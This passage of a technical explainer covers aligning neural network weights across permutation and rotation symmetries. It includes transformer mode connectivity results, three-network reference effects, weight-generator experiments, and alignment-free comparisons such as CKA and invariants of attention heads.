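Reordering neurons and heads uses only part of a transformer's freedom, since it leaves out the rotations of the residual stream. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, include them. They first fold the weights and convert LayerNorm to RMSNorm, as SliceGPT does. Their weight matching then has three parts, which they repeat because each depends on the others:

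1. *The residual stream.* Let R_A and R_B contain the weights along the stream, with one column per coordinate. The rotation Q that minimizes ‖R_A − R_BQ‖ is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of R_BᵀR_A.
2. *Feed-forward neurons.* After rotating B, match the neurons of each layer as before.
3. *Attention heads.* Let M = W_QW_Kᵀ for a head of A, and N the same product for a head of B. The cost of pairing them is ‖M − QᵀNQ‖² plus the corresponding term for W_VW_O. Another assignment problem selects the pairs with the lowest total cost.

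Theus and colleagues also tested "learned matching". It starts from weight matching, then uses gradient descent to adjust the rotation and the permutations so that networks near the midpoint between the two originals have lower loss. They used six-layer vision transformers and a small six-layer version of GPT-2 trained on books. The table gives the loss barriers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Small GPT-2 |
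|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching, with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows show that the rotations eliminate a substantial barrier for the vision transformers and remove about three quarters of the remaining barrier for GPT-2.

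The language result rests on two small models trained for five epochs, and a barrier of 0.41 is still considerable. Theus and colleagues leave open whether larger language models behave the same way, and they list this as a limitation. Learned matching also uses training data and the loss. Its success shows that the orbit contains a well-connected member, but weight matching doesn't find that member.

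### Interpreting a large distance

Two networks that are close after alignment usually have similar outputs, because the outputs vary continuously with the weights. How close they must be depends on the network, so it helps to compare their distance with the distance between A and a copy of A known to behave almost identically, such as one rounded to half precision.

A large distance is harder to interpret because the search may have stopped at a poor permutation. In experiments by Theus and colleagues, learned matching barely changed the permutations from weight matching and made only modest corrections to the rotation, but these corrections lowered the barrier on CIFAR-10 from 0.36 to zero.

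The search may also have left out a symmetry. This happens if it reorders the dimensions of a transformer's residual stream without also rotating them, or if it ignores scale in a ReLU network.

A scrambling test like the one for canonical forms detects many failures of both kinds. After alignment, B and a scrambled copy of B should be equally far from A. If the distances differ only when the scramble includes rotations, for example, the method doesn't handle rotations properly. Passing the test doesn't prove that the alignment is the best possible, because the search could stop at equally poor permutations both times.

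Even a perfect search over every permutation can leave two networks with the same function far apart. Ainsworth and colleagues construct such a pair for inputs x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. Each network has two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons, and both compute

−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂).

Network A cuts off x₂ at zero in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while network B does the reverse. The layer that doesn't cut off an input adds a constant to keep it positive, so ReLU passes it on unchanged. The neurons can be ordered in only four ways, and a barrier remains in each. With the neurons in their original order, the midpoint's first-layer weights are all zero, so its output doesn't depend on its input.

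This pair was built by hand, and ordinary training may rarely produce anything like it. But the pair shows that a large distance doesn't prove that two functions differ.

### Adding a third network

A small example shows how a comparison can depend on the reference network. Suppose A, B and C each have two neurons, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point in these directions:

| Network | First neuron | Second neuron |
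|---|---|---|
| A | 0° | 180° |
| C | 60° | 240° |
| B | 120° | 300° |

A and B each match C best in the order shown, with corresponding neurons 60 degrees apart and each network 1.41 from C. But in this order, corresponding neurons of A and B are 120 degrees apart, and the two networks are 2.45 apart. Swapping B's neurons would reduce its distance from A to 1.41 but increase its distance from C to 2.45. No fixed ordering of each network's neurons makes all three distances 1.41, so the distance between A and B depends on which network is the reference.

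Sharma and colleagues looked for this effect in trained networks. They say networks have weak linear connectivity if each pair has a permutation that removes the barrier between them, and strong linear connectivity if one permutation per network removes the barriers between all pairs at once. They argue that the earlier experiments supported only the weak form. To test the strong form, they trained three networks, aligned two of them to the third, and measured the barrier between those two. The barrier was much higher than when they aligned the two directly. It fell as the networks became wider, so strong connectivity may hold for very wide networks. The high barrier could also reflect limits of the matching methods, since a better search might find permutations that work for all three.

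One permutation can still align many related networks. Sharma and colleagues aligned two VGG-16 classifiers at the end of training and applied the same permutation to their earlier checkpoints. Without alignment, the barrier in classification error between the fully trained networks was about 70 percentage points. With the final permutation, the barrier was between 3 and 8 points at every stage of training. Aligning the final checkpoints and reusing their permutation is therefore better than aligning each pair of early checkpoints separately, because weight matching often fails on early checkpoints. The permutation found before pruning also aligned the pruned networks.

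Aligning a larger collection of networks does not require a single reference. Ainsworth and colleagues repeatedly align each network to the average of the others. Theus and colleagues also cite a 2024 method by Crisostomi and colleagues that requires the permutations to be consistent, so that going from A to B to C and back to A returns every neuron to its starting place. In the example above, this requirement leaves at least one pair of networks farther apart than it could be.

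Erdogan aligned networks to a single reference when preparing training data for models that generate network weights. His first dataset came from 100 training runs of a breast cancer classifier with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Alignment reduced the mean barrier between pairs of networks from 0.244 to 0.07, so a common reference can work well in an easy case.

He then trained generators with and without alignment and normalization. One model used the original scales, a second used normalized weights, and a third also restricted its steps to the spheres where normalized weights lie. The table gives the mean test loss of the generated networks.

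| Generator | Without alignment | With alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Original scales | 0.101 | 0.070 |
| Normalized weights | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| Normalized weights, steps on the spheres | 0.019 | 0.018 |

Normalization appears to help far more than alignment. Alignment may add little because the generators already process neurons without regard to their order. However, the loss isn't a fair measure of normalization, because Erdogan also set the norm of the last layer to a fixed value, which changes the probabilities. Accuracy was between 98.8 and 99.8 percent for every generator.

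Normalization showed no clear advantage in a harder test on MNIST. All the generators used aligned weights, and the networks they produced had mean accuracies between 70.6 and 78.6 percent, mostly within one standard deviation of each other. Networks trained in the ordinary way reached 93.3 percent. The normalized generators had about twice the loss of the others at similar accuracy, which may again be because the last layer's norm is fixed.

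### Comparisons that need no alignment

Some measures give the same result whatever the order or rotation of either network. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations. Run both networks on the same inputs, and store the activations of one layer from each in matrices X and Y, with one row per input. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖²/(‖XᵀX‖·‖YᵀY‖).

Rotating Y by Q turns XᵀY into XᵀYQ and YᵀY into QᵀYᵀYQ, which leaves their norms and therefore CKA unchanged. CKA also doesn't depend on the overall scale of either matrix, and the two layers can have different widths. It is 1 exactly when the centered activations of the two layers differ only by a rotation and an overall scale.

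But CKA does depend on the scale of individual neurons. Take two uncorrelated ReLU neurons with variance 1, and let Y contain the same neurons with the first scaled by 10. The networks can still be equivalent, yet

CKA = (10² + 1²)/(√2·√(100² + 1²)) ≈ 0.71.

Dividing each hidden neuron's activations by their standard deviation fixes this. One shouldn't do the same to the residual stream, because the standard deviations of its coordinates change under rotation. In a LayerNorm model, one should instead subtract each token's mean over the coordinates, since that mean has no effect on later layers.

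CKA depends on the inputs chosen, and it doesn't measure what later layers do with the activations. The products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O only partly solve the problem of comparing weights, because rotating the residual stream turns M = W_QW_Kᵀ into QᵀMQ. Theus and colleagues therefore have to find a rotation before they can compare heads.

The singular values of M don't change under rotation, but they describe each head separately. Suppose both heads of network A have M = diag(1, 0), while network B has one head with diag(1, 0) and one with diag(0, 1). All four heads have singular values 1 and 0, but A's heads respond to the same direction and B's to different ones, so no rotation makes the networks match. Multiplying the two heads' matrices entry by entry and adding up the products gives 1 for A and 0 for B. Rotating the whole stream doesn't change this sum, so one can use it to compare how the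 heads within each network relate without aligning the streams.

If two models share a tokenizer, their vocabulary provides a common set of coordinates. The matrix W_E M W_Eᵀ contains the head's score for every pair of token embeddings, and rotating the stream doesn't change it because the rotations of W_E and M cancel. For GPT-2 Small this matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, but comparing two models doesn't require computing them. If E_A and E_B are the two embedding matrices and C = E_AᵀE_B, the dot product of the two large matrices is

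⟨M_A, C M_B Cᵀ⟩,

which uses only 768 × 768 matrices. This comparison is most informative for the first layer, because heads in later layers also read what earlier layers have written to the stream.

With rotary embeddings, W_QW_Kᵀ gives a head's scores only for two tokens at the same position. At other distances, the scores also depend on how far each pair of coordinates has rotated. If Q_p and K_p contain the two query columns and the two key columns of pair p, and J is a rotation by 90 degrees, one needs both Q_pK_pᵀ and Q_pJK_pᵀ for every pair to determine the scores at all distances. Changing the basis inside the head doesn't change these products.
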